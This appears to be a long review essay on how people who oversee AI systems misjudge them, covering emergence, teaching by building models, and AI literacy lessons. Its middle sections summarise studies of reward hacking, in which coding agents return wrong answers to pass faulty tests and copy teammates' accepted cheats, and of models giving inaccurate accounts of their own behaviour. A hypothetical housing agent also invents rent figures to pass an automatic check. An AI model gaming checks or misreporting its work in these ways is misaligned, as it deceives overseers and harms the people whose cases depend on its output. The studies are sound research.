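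One explanation, from *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), is that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They take success on a task that is hard for humans, or failure on an easy one, as strong evidence about everything else the system does. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites similar work by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people rated a model as less accurate if it made its errors on tasks labelled "easy".

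This reasoning works for people, since anyone who can do calculus can almost certainly add, but a language model didn't learn in the order that schools teach. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes its performance as having "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, where a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The housing agent might perfectly handle a self-employed applicant with three sources of income, then misread a date on a simple wage slip. A reviewer who saw only the first file would skip checking the second, while one who saw only the mistake might stop using an agent that does most of the work better than they do. Dreyfuss and Raux found that mistaken beliefs like these can lead people to make poor decisions about whether to adopt AI.

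People also carry their general impression of a system from one task to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant whose accuracy was fixed at 30% for checking grammar, 60% for planning travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. For every 10 points higher that people rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted, although they saw the correct answer every time.

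Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because the participants could not know that the researchers had set each accuracy separately, and a real model's success on one task may well be evidence of how it will do on the next. The slow updating is harder to defend. It could easily be worse in a housing office, where reviewers may not learn the right answer for months, if ever.

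### How much the centralised-control bias explains

No published study appears to measure the centralised-control bias in people's beliefs about AI. The case that it causes these mistakes therefore rests on how well it fits them.

The centralised-control bias fits the first three misconceptions fairly well. The programmer is a leader who gave the orders in advance, and the mind is a leader inside the machine. The database is more like what Resnick called a seed, since the answer was supposedly there from the start. All three put the decision in one place, which a neural network doesn't have. Judging AI by what humans find difficult is a different kind of mistake. A patient may assume that a hospital that transplants hearts can set a broken finger, without imagining that one person runs the hospital. Overseers could therefore overcome the centralised-control bias completely and still make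 this mistake.

Another difficulty is that treating a model as a single agent can help people predict its behavior. Chen and colleagues based their videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to explain a complex system: by its physical workings, by what it is for, or by the intentions we attribute to it. Assuming that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen may help a player if it predicts the program's moves, even if no part of the program wants anything.

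Experiments on cheating suggest that someone who thinks of an AI model simply as honest can predict what it will do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code would always fail it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even though it could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

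The same approach would have failed with GPT-4.1. It cheated 9% of the time when the record of its teammates' work contained no accepted cheats, and 86% when it contained one. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So it is reasonable to say that a model has traits, but risky to rely on them in situations where nobody has tested it.

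Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Vaid trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to detect when it had been told that cheating was allowed. The difference between the model's average activations with and without that permission defines a direction, and the probe measures how far along it each new case falls. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35.

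So something can be spread over many units and still be readable as one number, which allows a position between "one part decides" and "there is nothing to find". But the evidence is thin, because the margins of error for the two scores overlap and the probe doesn't show that this direction caused any cheating. Permission is also a fact about the model's situation, not a trait, which would have to persist across situations.

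Even if a model behaves like an agent, it may not be a good source of information about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how many times in 100 similar situations they would do things such as change an answer because a user disagreed, and how many times a typical AI assistant would. The models answered exactly zero for themselves 72% to 75% of the time, and for a typical assistant about half the time. Yet their answers about themselves predicted how each model differed from the others no better than their answers about a typical assistant did. A reviewer who wants to know how the housing agent handles pressure from applicants should look at files where applicants pushed back, because asking the agent is unlikely to help.

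### When there are many agents

The centralised-control bias applies most literally to groups of agents, which consist of separate parts reacting to one another. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied such groups with a simple game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each round, two agents picked at random from a group each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds, and none has the goal of getting the whole group to agree, yet nearly every group ended up agreeing.

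To study large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for each of the 1,365 memories an agent could have, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. In one case, the model was GPT-4o and the words were "White" and "African". A single agent with no memories had no preference, but groups did:

| Agents in the group | Share of agreeing groups that chose "African" |
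|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

We can't predict from an agent's first choice how it will react to the choices it sees later. If agents are slightly quicker to adopt one word than the other, the difference builds up over many rounds. Early choices that happen to favor the other word can outweigh this difference in a small group, but such luck averages out in a large one. The group can even reverse its members' preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

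An overseer who tested one agent, found no bias and approved a thousand copies would be wrong about the group. If the overseer then noticed that all the copies agreed, they might look for an instruction nobody had given. The "misalignment" in the paper's title refers only to this gap between individual and group, not to a conflict with human values. Choosing between two words is also far simpler than deciding who gets rent support.

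Vaid's experiments are closer to real work. Most of them used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

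Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing in these networks was labelled as accepted. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

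Suppose something similar happens at the housing office. The office runs many copies of its agent, which can read one another's approved drafts, and an automatic check approves any draft with every box filled in. One copy invents a rent figure to fill an empty box, and soon dozens are doing it. A manager who looks for a ringleader will shut down the copy that did it first and think the problem is solved, even though the invented figures are still in the shared drafts, the check still approves them, and every other copy runs on the same model.

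Vaid's results suggest that the manager should have started with the check:

| Change | Agents that cheated before | Agents that cheated after |
|---|---|---|
| The cheater recommends the cheat in the team chat | 54 of 84 | 53 of 84 |
| An honest agent warns the team in the chat | 54 of 84 | 18 of 84 |
| The record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

The cheater's recommendation made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a ringleader. Agents also cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents who weren't told this, only 4 cheated, although they had been told that they were part of a team.

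However, looking for a single cause wasn't entirely wrong. The planted cheater did act as a seed in the networks, and the sentence about acceptance was clearly a central cause. The manager's mistake would be to assume that the cause must be one of the agents.

The idea that real managers would make that mistake is a guess based on ants and traffic. Vaid and Flint and colleagues measured what agents do, and neither studied the people who oversee them. The analogy also has limits because agents, unlike cars in a traffic jam, can read a warning and act on it. But the timing of the warning matters a great deal. 20% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated despite the same warning once it did.

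## Whether building a system teaches more than watching it

A trainer can tell the housing manager in one sentence that a group of agents may pick up a bad habit without any one agent leading the others into it. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who spent decades studying how children learn, would have expected the manager to understand this much better after building a system in which it happens. His theory, constructionism, is the main argument for having overseers build systems themselves. Its critics reply that beginners usually learn more when shown what to do. Most of the relevant experiments used simulations of things like traffic and molecules. They tested whether people could explain a system, which is easier to measure than whether they could predict its failures.

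### What constructionism claims

Kahn and Winters (2021), in *Constructionism and AI*, trace constructionism from Logo, a programming language for children that Papert began designing in 1966. They take the theory's core from a 1991 statement by Papert and Idit Harel that people learn especially well when "consciously engaged in constructing a public entity". The entity might be a program or a robot, and it is public if other people can see it and comment on it. Kahn and Winters read "consciously engaged" as using ideas you already have while examining your own thinking.

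Some hands-on exercises barely meet this standard. Google's Teachable Machine lets anyone train an image classifier on a web page by supplying a few examples of each category. Kahn and Winters admire it but call it only a step towards constructionism, because teaching guides rarely suggest that pupils build anything with the model they have trained.

Resnick's traffic and ant projects suggest a cycle through which building could correct a wrong mental model. The learner writes rules for the parts, predicts what the whole will do, and runs the program. When the result differs from the prediction, the learner looks for the cause and revises the program or their idea of how it works.

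The Game of Life, a simulation by the mathematician John Conway, is small enough that a person can follow the whole cycle by hand. In *Instruction in Computer Modeling Can Support Broad Application of Complex Systems Knowledge* (Tullis and Goldstone, 2017), high-school students programmed it. The world is a grid of squares, and each square is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other squares die or stay dead.

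Suppose the learner puts three live squares in a row and predicts that the row will either grow or die out. Instead, it becomes a column, then a row again, and keeps alternating for ever. Turning isn't in the rules, so the learner has to count neighbours to find the cause. The two end squares have one live neighbour each, so they die, while the middle square has two and survives. The squares directly above and below the middle each touch all three live squares, so they come alive. This makes a column of three, which the same rules turn back into a row.

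The learner might now conclude that rows flip, and predict that a row of four will flip too. Instead, it becomes a solid block three squares high and two wide, then a ring of six live squares around two dead ones, which never changes. The learner's first correction was also wrong, and they would discover this only by making another prediction.

Someone who only watched the row flip could still suspect that the program contained an instruction to flip it, but the person who wrote the rules knows that it doesn't. Tullis and Goldstone argue similarly that learners who program only the individual parts can see that the large pattern needs no rule of its own. This is the best reason to expect building to weaken the centralised-control bias.

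The argument is weaker for neural networks, whose builders write only the training procedure. A reviewer who has trained a small model can be sure that nobody wrote a rule about missing rental contracts, but reading the code won't show them the rule the model learned.

A surprise does not always lead to a better idea. On Chi's theory, learners may just swap one wrong explanation for another. *Refining Student Thinking through Computational Modeling* gives a more hopeful example, though of only one student, whose understanding of how Ebola spreads changed in small steps as she built, tested and debugged a model of it.

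### The case against

In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that leaving beginners to work things out ignores the limits of working memory, which can handle only a few new items at once. A beginner searching for a solution has little capacity left to learn from the search, a problem that studying a solved example avoids.

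They rely partly on a 2004 experiment by David Klahr and Milena Nigam, in which third- and fourth-graders learned to set up fair tests with balls and ramps, changing one thing at a time. Of the children who had a teacher explain good and bad set-ups, 77% mastered the method, compared with 23% of those who experimented on their own without feedback. The few who discovered it for themselves were no better at judging other people's experiments than the children who had learned it from the teacher.

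A housing office reviewer with no programming experience could spend the morning of a building exercise looking for a missing bracket, and learn about code syntax rather than how the model behaves.

Tullis and Goldstone make the opposite claim about mental effort. They say nobody can track hundreds of interacting parts in their head, so a program that tracks them frees the learner to think about the result. Both claims can be true, because running a program saves attention even though writing one uses it up. But then a ready-made model looks better than either side suggests, since the learner saves attention without having to write the program.

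Constructionists can fairly answer that they never wanted to leave learners alone. Kahn and Winters say the approach doesn't exclude the teacher, and Resnick guided his own students. Kirschner and colleagues also accept that guidance matters less once people know enough to guide themselves. Their evidence is strong against having reviewers build models without guidance, but it is much less relevant to building with a good teacher.

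The other old objection is that what people learn from programming doesn't transfer to other tasks. Many enthusiasts in the 1980s hoped that Logo would make children better thinkers in general. Tullis and Goldstone report that Roy Pea and Midian Kurland tested this in 1984 and found that programming lessons improved neither planning nor general problem-solving.

Later evidence is more favorable. In *The cognitive benefits of learning computer programming* (2019), Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros combined 105 studies. On average, people who learned to program scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than people who didn't, enough to lift an average student above about 69% of the comparison group. The advantage was 0.75 on tests close to programming and 0.47 on less related ones, such as mathematics and creative thinking. However, it was significantly smaller when the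 comparison group also had lessons of some kind, so part of the benefit probably comes from being taught anything.

Overseers need what they learn from a small model to help them judge a larger one. Papert's followers hoped that programming would improve creative thinking, which is a much broader kind of transfer and perhaps a harder one.

### Four ways of using the same kind of model

Hashem and Mioduser (2012), in *The Contribution of Agent Based Modeling to Students' Evolving Understanding of Complexity*, compared building with several lighter ways of using a model. They worked with 121 first-year science students at Al-Quds University in Jerusalem, who all had a two-hour introduction to NetLogo, a programming language much like Resnick's StarLogo. The students then did different things:

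- Observation (29 students): watch two ready-made models and describe how the parts interact.
- Exploration (33 students): see each model under one set of conditions, then again with one or two settings changed.
- Manipulation (28 students): say how the system would respond to a change, make the change, explain the result and compare it with the prediction.
- Design (31 students): learn to program in NetLogo well enough to construct the models.

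The students filled in a worksheet about each model, and the researchers scored each answer as "clockwork" or "complex", the two views that Jacobson distinguished. A student called Salem gave a typical clockwork answer when asked how traffic jams occur, blaming an accident or a bad road. The interviewer told him to suppose there were no accidents and the road was good. "Let's say if we have a traffic light," he replied. This is what Chi would predict, since Salem gave up two outside causes and immediately found another.

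All four groups improved between a test at the start and the same test at the end. The worksheets showed large differences between them:

| Complex answers about | Observation | Exploration | Manipulation | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | 40% | 60% | 65% | 66% |
| Self-organisation | 32% | 53% | 54% | 83% |
| Decentralisation | 32% | 42% | 61% | 52% |
| Feedback within the system (one question) | 52% | 41% | 38% | 86% |
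| How systems are governed (one question) | 33% | 42% | 75% | 53% |

Hashem and Mioduser conclude that learning by modelling plays a major role in understanding complexity, and the designers' scores on self-organisation and feedback are impressive. The scores also make sense. To program a traffic jam, you have to write down how each car reacts to the car in front, so you can hardly miss that the cars affect one another, as you might if you were only moving a slider.

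But the designers did worse than the manipulators on the question about how systems are governed, which is the closest to the centralised-control bias. They also scored 9 points lower on decentralisation, although with groups this small that gap could easily be due to chance. If building a system stopped people from looking for a central controller, the designers should have scored higher on both.

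The designers also spent at least 16 times as long with NetLogo as the other groups. Their introduction to programming took 48 hours, while the other groups had two 90-minute sessions. The designers' lead on feedback may come from building models, from long practice, or from many hours with a teacher who knew what the researchers were interested in. The manipulators' lead is more remarkable because they gained it in three hours.

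There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Hashem and Mioduser don't say that they assigned students to groups at random. Their statistical tests treat every answer as if it came from a different person, though each student gave several, so the results look more certain than they are. Answers also depended heavily on the model, with students in the exploration group giving decentralised answers 67% of the time about the simpler model and only 18% of the time about the more complex one. Since the worksheets asked about models the students had just been using, high scores don't show that students could apply the ideas elsewhere.

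### A week of programming

Tullis and Goldstone wanted to test whether students could apply the ideas elsewhere. Tullis taught NetLogo in five 65-minute lessons to a high-school computer science class of 28, most of whom had written little or no code. Including the tests, these students had about a ninth of the designers' 48 hours.

Each day Tullis introduced a few commands, and the students predicted how changing them would affect the program, then tried it. They then received exact rules for the individual parts of a new model, but nobody told them what pattern to expect. In the last ten minutes, the class went through one way of writing the program, and Tullis asked how the rules had produced what they saw.

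On the third day, for example, the students scattered turtles at random. A turtle moved towards any other turtle it saw ahead, and otherwise stayed where it was. Each turtle then turned by a small random amount. Tight clusters formed, but only if the turning was partly random. Without turning, a turtle facing empty space would have faced it forever. The next day the students built a grid of blue and yellow squares, in which each square took the colour of most of its neighbours. Physicists use this as a model of magnetism, but the same code could represent voters who adopt their neighbours' politics. Tullis and Goldstone hoped that noticing such similarities in the code would help students recognise the same structure in systems that look nothing alike.

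The test had 11 questions about things the class hadn't modelled, such as how fireflies flash together and how pine cones get their spirals. The average score rose from 3.93 to 5.46, an effect size of 0.91, which researchers usually call large. Of the 26 students who took the test both times, 21 improved. The explanations also changed. At the start of the week, a student called Jacob wrote that the patterns made by fireflies and geese were "inherent in their genes". By the end he thought an animal might change what it was doing "depending on what the organism next to it is doing".

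The study had no comparison class, and the students answered the same questions twice. Even after the week, they got only about half the points. Tullis also designed the lessons, taught them, wrote the test and analysed the data.

The marking is another problem, because some of the improvement may be students learning what sort of answer Tullis liked. In the written answers, a student earned half a point for saying that a simple rule can produce a complex pattern, and the class had spent the week watching simple rules do that. One student wrote about pine cones that "It only takes simple rules to create a pattern," without suggesting a rule. Genes weren't a bad answer either, since a cell that responds to its neighbours still has to get its way of responding from somewhere.

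Tullis and Goldstone repeated the course the following year with a class of 15, this time using different questions before and after. Where one version of the test asked about geese, the other asked about fireflies, and students took the two versions in random order. Only 11 students were present for both tests. Their average rose from 1.57 to 2.67 out of 6, an effect size of 0.65, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between students, the odds of a correct answer were significantly higher after the course, by a factor of 2.5.

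So having seen the questions before probably wasn't the only reason the first class improved. But the second class had no comparison group either, and five lessons on emergence from an enthusiastic expert might have helped even without any programming. Tullis and Goldstone think ready-made models would have taught the students less, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

Tullis and Goldstone point out a gap in their own course. The students always started with rules and discovered the pattern, but on the test they had to work out the rules from a pattern. Overseers face the same problem as students on the test. The housing reviewer, for example, sees a run of strange refusals and must work backwards to a cause. Tullis and Goldstone suggest having learners start from a whole system's behaviour and find rules that reproduce it, and a course for overseers should probably include a lot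 of this.

### Building against using a finished model

*EvoBuild* (Wagh and Wilensky, 2018) comes closest to a fair comparison. In six seventh-grade classes at two schools, some pupils built models of evolution with a simple programming toolkit, while others explored ready-made models of the same processes. Both groups had the same number of class periods, and the builders had to use some of theirs to learn the toolkit. The builders still learned more about the mechanisms of evolution.

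Extra time can't explain that result, although differences between the classes might explain some of it. The toolkit also contributed to it. Wagh and Wilensky designed it so beginners could start almost at once, and they accept that this limits what anyone can build with it. An overseer's course could accept the same limit by supplying most of the code for a small model and leaving the reviewers to write the part that matters.

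A larger study found no such benefit. *Modelling activities integrating construction and simulation supported explanatory and evaluative reasoning* compared undergraduates in an introductory biology lab. Some built and revised a computer model of how a bacterium regulates its genes, then investigated a finished version, while the rest only investigated the finished version. The researchers analysed 335 diagrams or other conceptual models that students made afterwards and found no significant difference between the two groups' mental models. They did report a benefit in how students reasoned while they worked, based on recordings of ten small groups.

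This null result is hard for constructionism to explain, because the builders did everything the others did and also built something. Perhaps building helps only with harder questions. *Physics education improves when students make their own computer models* (2009) describes research in which students who modelled the Earth's energy did better on the more complex test questions. A test that is too easy, or that covers only the main parts of a system and how they connect, might miss this benefit. But this explanation was proposed after the result was known, and the result should still lower confidence that a week of building is better than a day with a good simulation.

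How much students learn from simulations also depends on the subject. In *Micro-macro compatibility* (Samon and Levy, 2017), 92 seventh-graders studied gases through discussions and laboratory work. Of these, 47 also used simulations of individual particles, while the other 45 had lectures and a textbook. The simulation group learned more about diffusion and density but no more about pressure or temperature. Samon and Levy explain this by arguing that simulations help most where the parts behave unlike the whole, as they do in diffusion.

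If that holds for AI, simulations should help overseers most with cases like a group of agents settling on a word that no single agent preferred. When a system behaves much as its parts do, a simulation would add little and an ordinary explanation would be enough.

### Simply telling people about emergence

If Chi is right about the missing category, it may be much easier to teach people directly what an emergent process is than to have them build systems. *Learning about Emergence and Heat Transfer* describes a 2005 experiment in which Chi randomly assigned 41 eighth- and ninth-graders to one of two online courses. One began with a general lesson on emergence that contrasted aeroplanes flying in a V, where the lead pilot tells the others where to go, with geese, where each bird looks for the easiest place to fly. The other began with a lesson on the nature of science.

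Both groups then studied diffusion with the same animations. The emergence group answered questions that linked the animations to emergence, while the comparison group answered questions that only drew attention to what was on the screen. Afterwards everyone had the same lesson on how heat spreads.

The emergence group gained significantly more on diffusion, with an effect size of 1.6. But the comparison group's was 1.4, so its pupils learned a great deal from the text and animations without hearing about emergence. On heat, only the emergence group improved significantly, though the difference between the two groups' gains wasn't significant. Chi suspects that the pupils knew too little about energy to make the connection. She also acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the general lesson from that of the linking questions, a weakness she accepted because she had so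 few pupils.

Other experiments have had the same trouble getting students to apply a lesson to other topics. In *Student Learning of Emergent Science Processes Using the PAIR-C Framework*, VanBibber, Lai and colleagues (2020) used PAIR-C, Chi's current theory, to teach 20 students about diffusion and natural selection, while 17 others had ordinary lessons. The PAIR-C students did better on diffusion, but not on osmosis, which is closely related, or even on natural selection, which they had also been taught.

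Su, Chi and Nagashima (2026) had more success with natural selection in *Applying the PAIR-C Framework to foster deep understanding and address misconceptions*. They randomly assigned 50 undergraduates to a PAIR-C course or a traditional one, both of which used simulations. The PAIR-C students understood the subject more deeply and had fewer misconceptions. This is evidence that a good explanation adds something to a simulation. But neither group became significantly better at explaining natural selection in other contexts, according to *Fostering Deep Understandings of Emergent Science Concepts* (Su, 2023), a dissertation that seems to describe the same experiment. The groups also didn't differ significantly in explaining other emergent phenomena.

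In *Using Different Instructional Supports to Help Students Learn Emergent Processes* (2020), Gao found some transfer and a possible reason why there is so little. Chinese middle-school students who learned the attributes that distinguish emergent from direct processes did better than students who saw only examples, even on questions about diffusion that were quite unlike the lesson. But they were no better at classifying new processes as emergent or direct. Students seem to have judged new examples by appearance, since they tended to mention emergent attributes when an example looked like the emergent one from the lesson, and nobody mentioned them when it looked like the direct one.

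That seriously weakens the idea that one general lesson will prepare overseers for whatever system the office buys next. A reviewer might learn that ants have no leader and still not see how that applies to a language model.

Tullis and Goldstone's classes improved on unfamiliar phenomena, but this doesn't show that programming transfers better than explanation. Chi and Su had comparison groups, which let them see that their general lesson had added little to transfer. Without those groups, the 2005 pupils' progress on heat would have looked like a success too. Tullis and Goldstone's result might also shrink if set against a comparison group.

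### Getting learners to explain

Building may also help because it makes people think hard about why something happens, but there are simpler ways to do that. *Learning from self-explaining emergent phenomena* (2014) reports a controlled experiment in which students who explained diffusion to themselves learned significantly more than students who only read about it. An earlier study had found no link between self-explanation and learning about emergence.

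Gao got opposite results from two groups of students. In a pilot study at an American graduate school of education, students who explained a simulation to themselves understood its causes better than students who received an explanation. Among the Chinese middle-school students, those who received explanations did better. Kirschner and colleagues would probably say that the younger students knew too little to explain anything to themselves, but lack of knowledge can't fully account for the difference, because self-explanation also helped the graduate students who had never studied diffusion. Gao suggests that the reason may be working memory, which improves with age, or different attitudes to being taught.

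Housing reviewers are adults, so the graduate students are probably the better comparison. Asking reviewers to write down why a model behaved as it did takes almost no effort, and it works as well with a ready-made model as with one they built. Someone should check what they write, though, because a fluent explanation, like the one Salem gave his interviewer about traffic jams, can still be wrong.

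### Construction, prediction or time

Extra time is the easiest of these to rule out as the whole explanation. The builders in Wagh and Wilensky's study learned more in the same number of lessons, and the biology students who built a model before investigating one did not end up with better mental models despite the extra work. Time surely matters for learning to program, but there is little sign that more hours change how people think about emergent systems.

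The best evidence that making predictions helps people learn comes from a comparison that Hashem and Mioduser don't emphasise, between their exploration and manipulation groups. Both groups spent three hours with ready-made models. The main difference was that the manipulation group predicted what each change would do, made it themselves and checked the result. 75% of their answers about how systems are governed were complex, compared with 42% of the exploration group's. The groups were nearly level on emergence and self-organisation, and the manipulation group was slightly behind on feedback. Predicting and checking therefore seem to have reduced the tendency to look for a controller, which is what overseers' training most needs to change, but to have helped with little else. However, an interviewer also asked the manipulation group questions about each change, and those questions may have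 contributed to what they learned.

Prediction with feedback is not enough on its own. In the baseball experiment by Glasgow and colleagues, people who saw only the pictures got feedback after every prediction and still scored lower than they would have by always trusting the classifier. They could see when they were wrong but couldn't find out why, whereas the learner with the flipping row in the Game of Life could find out by counting neighbours.

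Together, these studies suggest to me that the failed prediction and the search for its cause weaken the centralised-control bias more than any other part of the cycle. No single study would be enough to support that reading.

Building a system makes that search easier, because the builder can open the program and change any part of it. A ready-made model allows some of the same searching if it has enough settings to change.

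Construction itself probably also improves people's grasp of mechanism. That would fit both the EvoBuild pupils' results and the designers' high scores on feedback. It would help a housing reviewer most with diagnosis, which involves working out how one part of a system affects another. But no experiment here varied construction and prediction separately while holding time fixed, so how much each contributes is still a matter of judgement.

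For the housing office, the order of the exercises may matter more than their number. Reviewers could start with a small ready-made model, write down what they expect before each change, and find the cause whenever they are wrong. They could then build their own model, again recording their predictions. A reviewer who spends the week getting code to run without making predictions could finish with a working model and still misunderstand how it works.

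## What explanations achieve on their own

Instead of having its reviewers build models, the housing office could give them a general lesson on how AI works, attach an explanation to each of the agent's drafts, or show them a selection of cases that the agent got right and wrong. Each of these costs much less than a week of building, so building is worth the money only if it works better than the best of them.

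### A general lesson

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson that took about four minutes to read. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or the lesson, a longer text that also covered how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. The students then worked through eight maths puzzles. Each came with an answer that ChatGPT had given, and the students decided whether to use it or solve the puzzle themselves. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

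| What students read | Used ChatGPT's answer when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| Longer text | 63.2% | 48.7% |

The longer text made students significantly less likely to use right answers. It may also have made them less likely to use wrong ones, but with so few students the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Good oversight needs a wide gap between how often students use right answers and how often they use wrong ones, and with the longer text that gap shrank from 25 points to under 15.

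A lesson that only makes people warier can do a lot of harm when the AI is usually right. Suppose the housing agent drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. If the lesson changed reviewers as much as it changed these students, the reviewers would catch about 4 more of the 50 errors but reject about 168 more correct drafts.

Urging people to be sceptical has much the same problem. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tried it in experiments where people sorted geometric shapes with an AI whose advice got steadily worse. The warnings didn't improve people's performance and tended to lower it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre that ran the project.

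Some short lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, who warned people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. The warning reduced over-reliance, perhaps because it gave people a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

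In 2022 Chiang and Yin went on to test tutorials on machine learning. People who were good at the task themselves came to rely less on the model for unfamiliar kinds of case, but people who were bad at it didn't. That is encouraging for the housing office, whose reviewers know the rules. It also suggests a lesson on AI can't replace knowledge of the job.

### Two hours instead of four minutes

A longer lesson had clearer effects in a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave 76 students a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, while 40 others had no workshop. Two days later, all 116 worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, but three of these questions left out important information, so the chatbot would probably answer them badly.

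Students from the workshop used 51.5% of these incomplete questions as they stood, compared with 66.7% for the other students. When workshop students did use one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others, a large difference (effect size 0.80). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final answers improved only modestly, from 10.3 to 11.4 points out of 20.

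Oddly, the workshop students weren't significantly better at telling complete questions from incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act on doubts they would have had anyway. Overseers also need to act on their doubts, since noticing a bad draft doesn't help if they then approve it.

But the workshop also included practice. In small groups, the students predicted whether a question would get a good answer, tried it on a chatbot, judged the result and revised the question. Similar predicting and checking seemed to help Hashem and Mioduser's students, so the workshop may be better evidence for practice than for explanation. The school also assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the comparison group didn't get a different two-hour lesson in place of the workshop.

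### Feeling that one understands

The Estonian students who read the longer text reported learning more about how ChatGPT works than the others did, but they made no better use of its answers. One possible reason is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. In their studies, people rated how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, wrote out step by step how each one works, then rated themselves again. The second ratings were lower because writing out the steps showed people how much they didn't know. The illusion was much weaker for facts and procedures, probably because people can easily test whether they know a capital city or a recipe.

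Explanations of AI seem likely to produce an illusion of understanding. "It predicts the next word" is easy to follow, and a reviewer who has heard it may wrongly feel that they know how the agent works.

Trainees' opinions are therefore a poor test of a lesson. Clerc and colleagues gave students a questionnaire about AI that included whether they knew ChatGPT's limits. Scores on it had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the students did on the science problems. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. Neither result proves that the illusion was the cause, because nobody asked the participants to write out an explanation and then rate themselves again.

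Builders could suffer from the illusion too. Someone whose model runs and produces sensible output has every reason to feel that they understand it.

### An explanation with every answer

The office could have the agent explain each draft instead of teaching reviewers about AI in general. A good deal of research has found that such explanations don't help people check answers, although they might be expected to. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance.

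Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found an exception in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

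In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the drawn route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. They could solve such a small maze about as easily as they could check the route. The drawn route made no clear difference at 25 by 25 either. In mazes of 50 by 50, which are hard to solve unaided, people accepted wrong suggestions less often when they saw the drawn route. Directions in words ("left, up, right") didn't help at any size, because people still had to trace them through the maze.

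Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Two further results support this. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Over-reliance fell when they raised the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents.

Paying people for correct answers may help less when checking is harder. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong. Payment raised the accuracy of people using the model from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27%.

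The drawn route helped because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. For the housing agent, the nearest equivalent would be a link from each income figure to its source line on the wage slip. A paragraph of reasons is harder to check because it can read well even when it is wrong.

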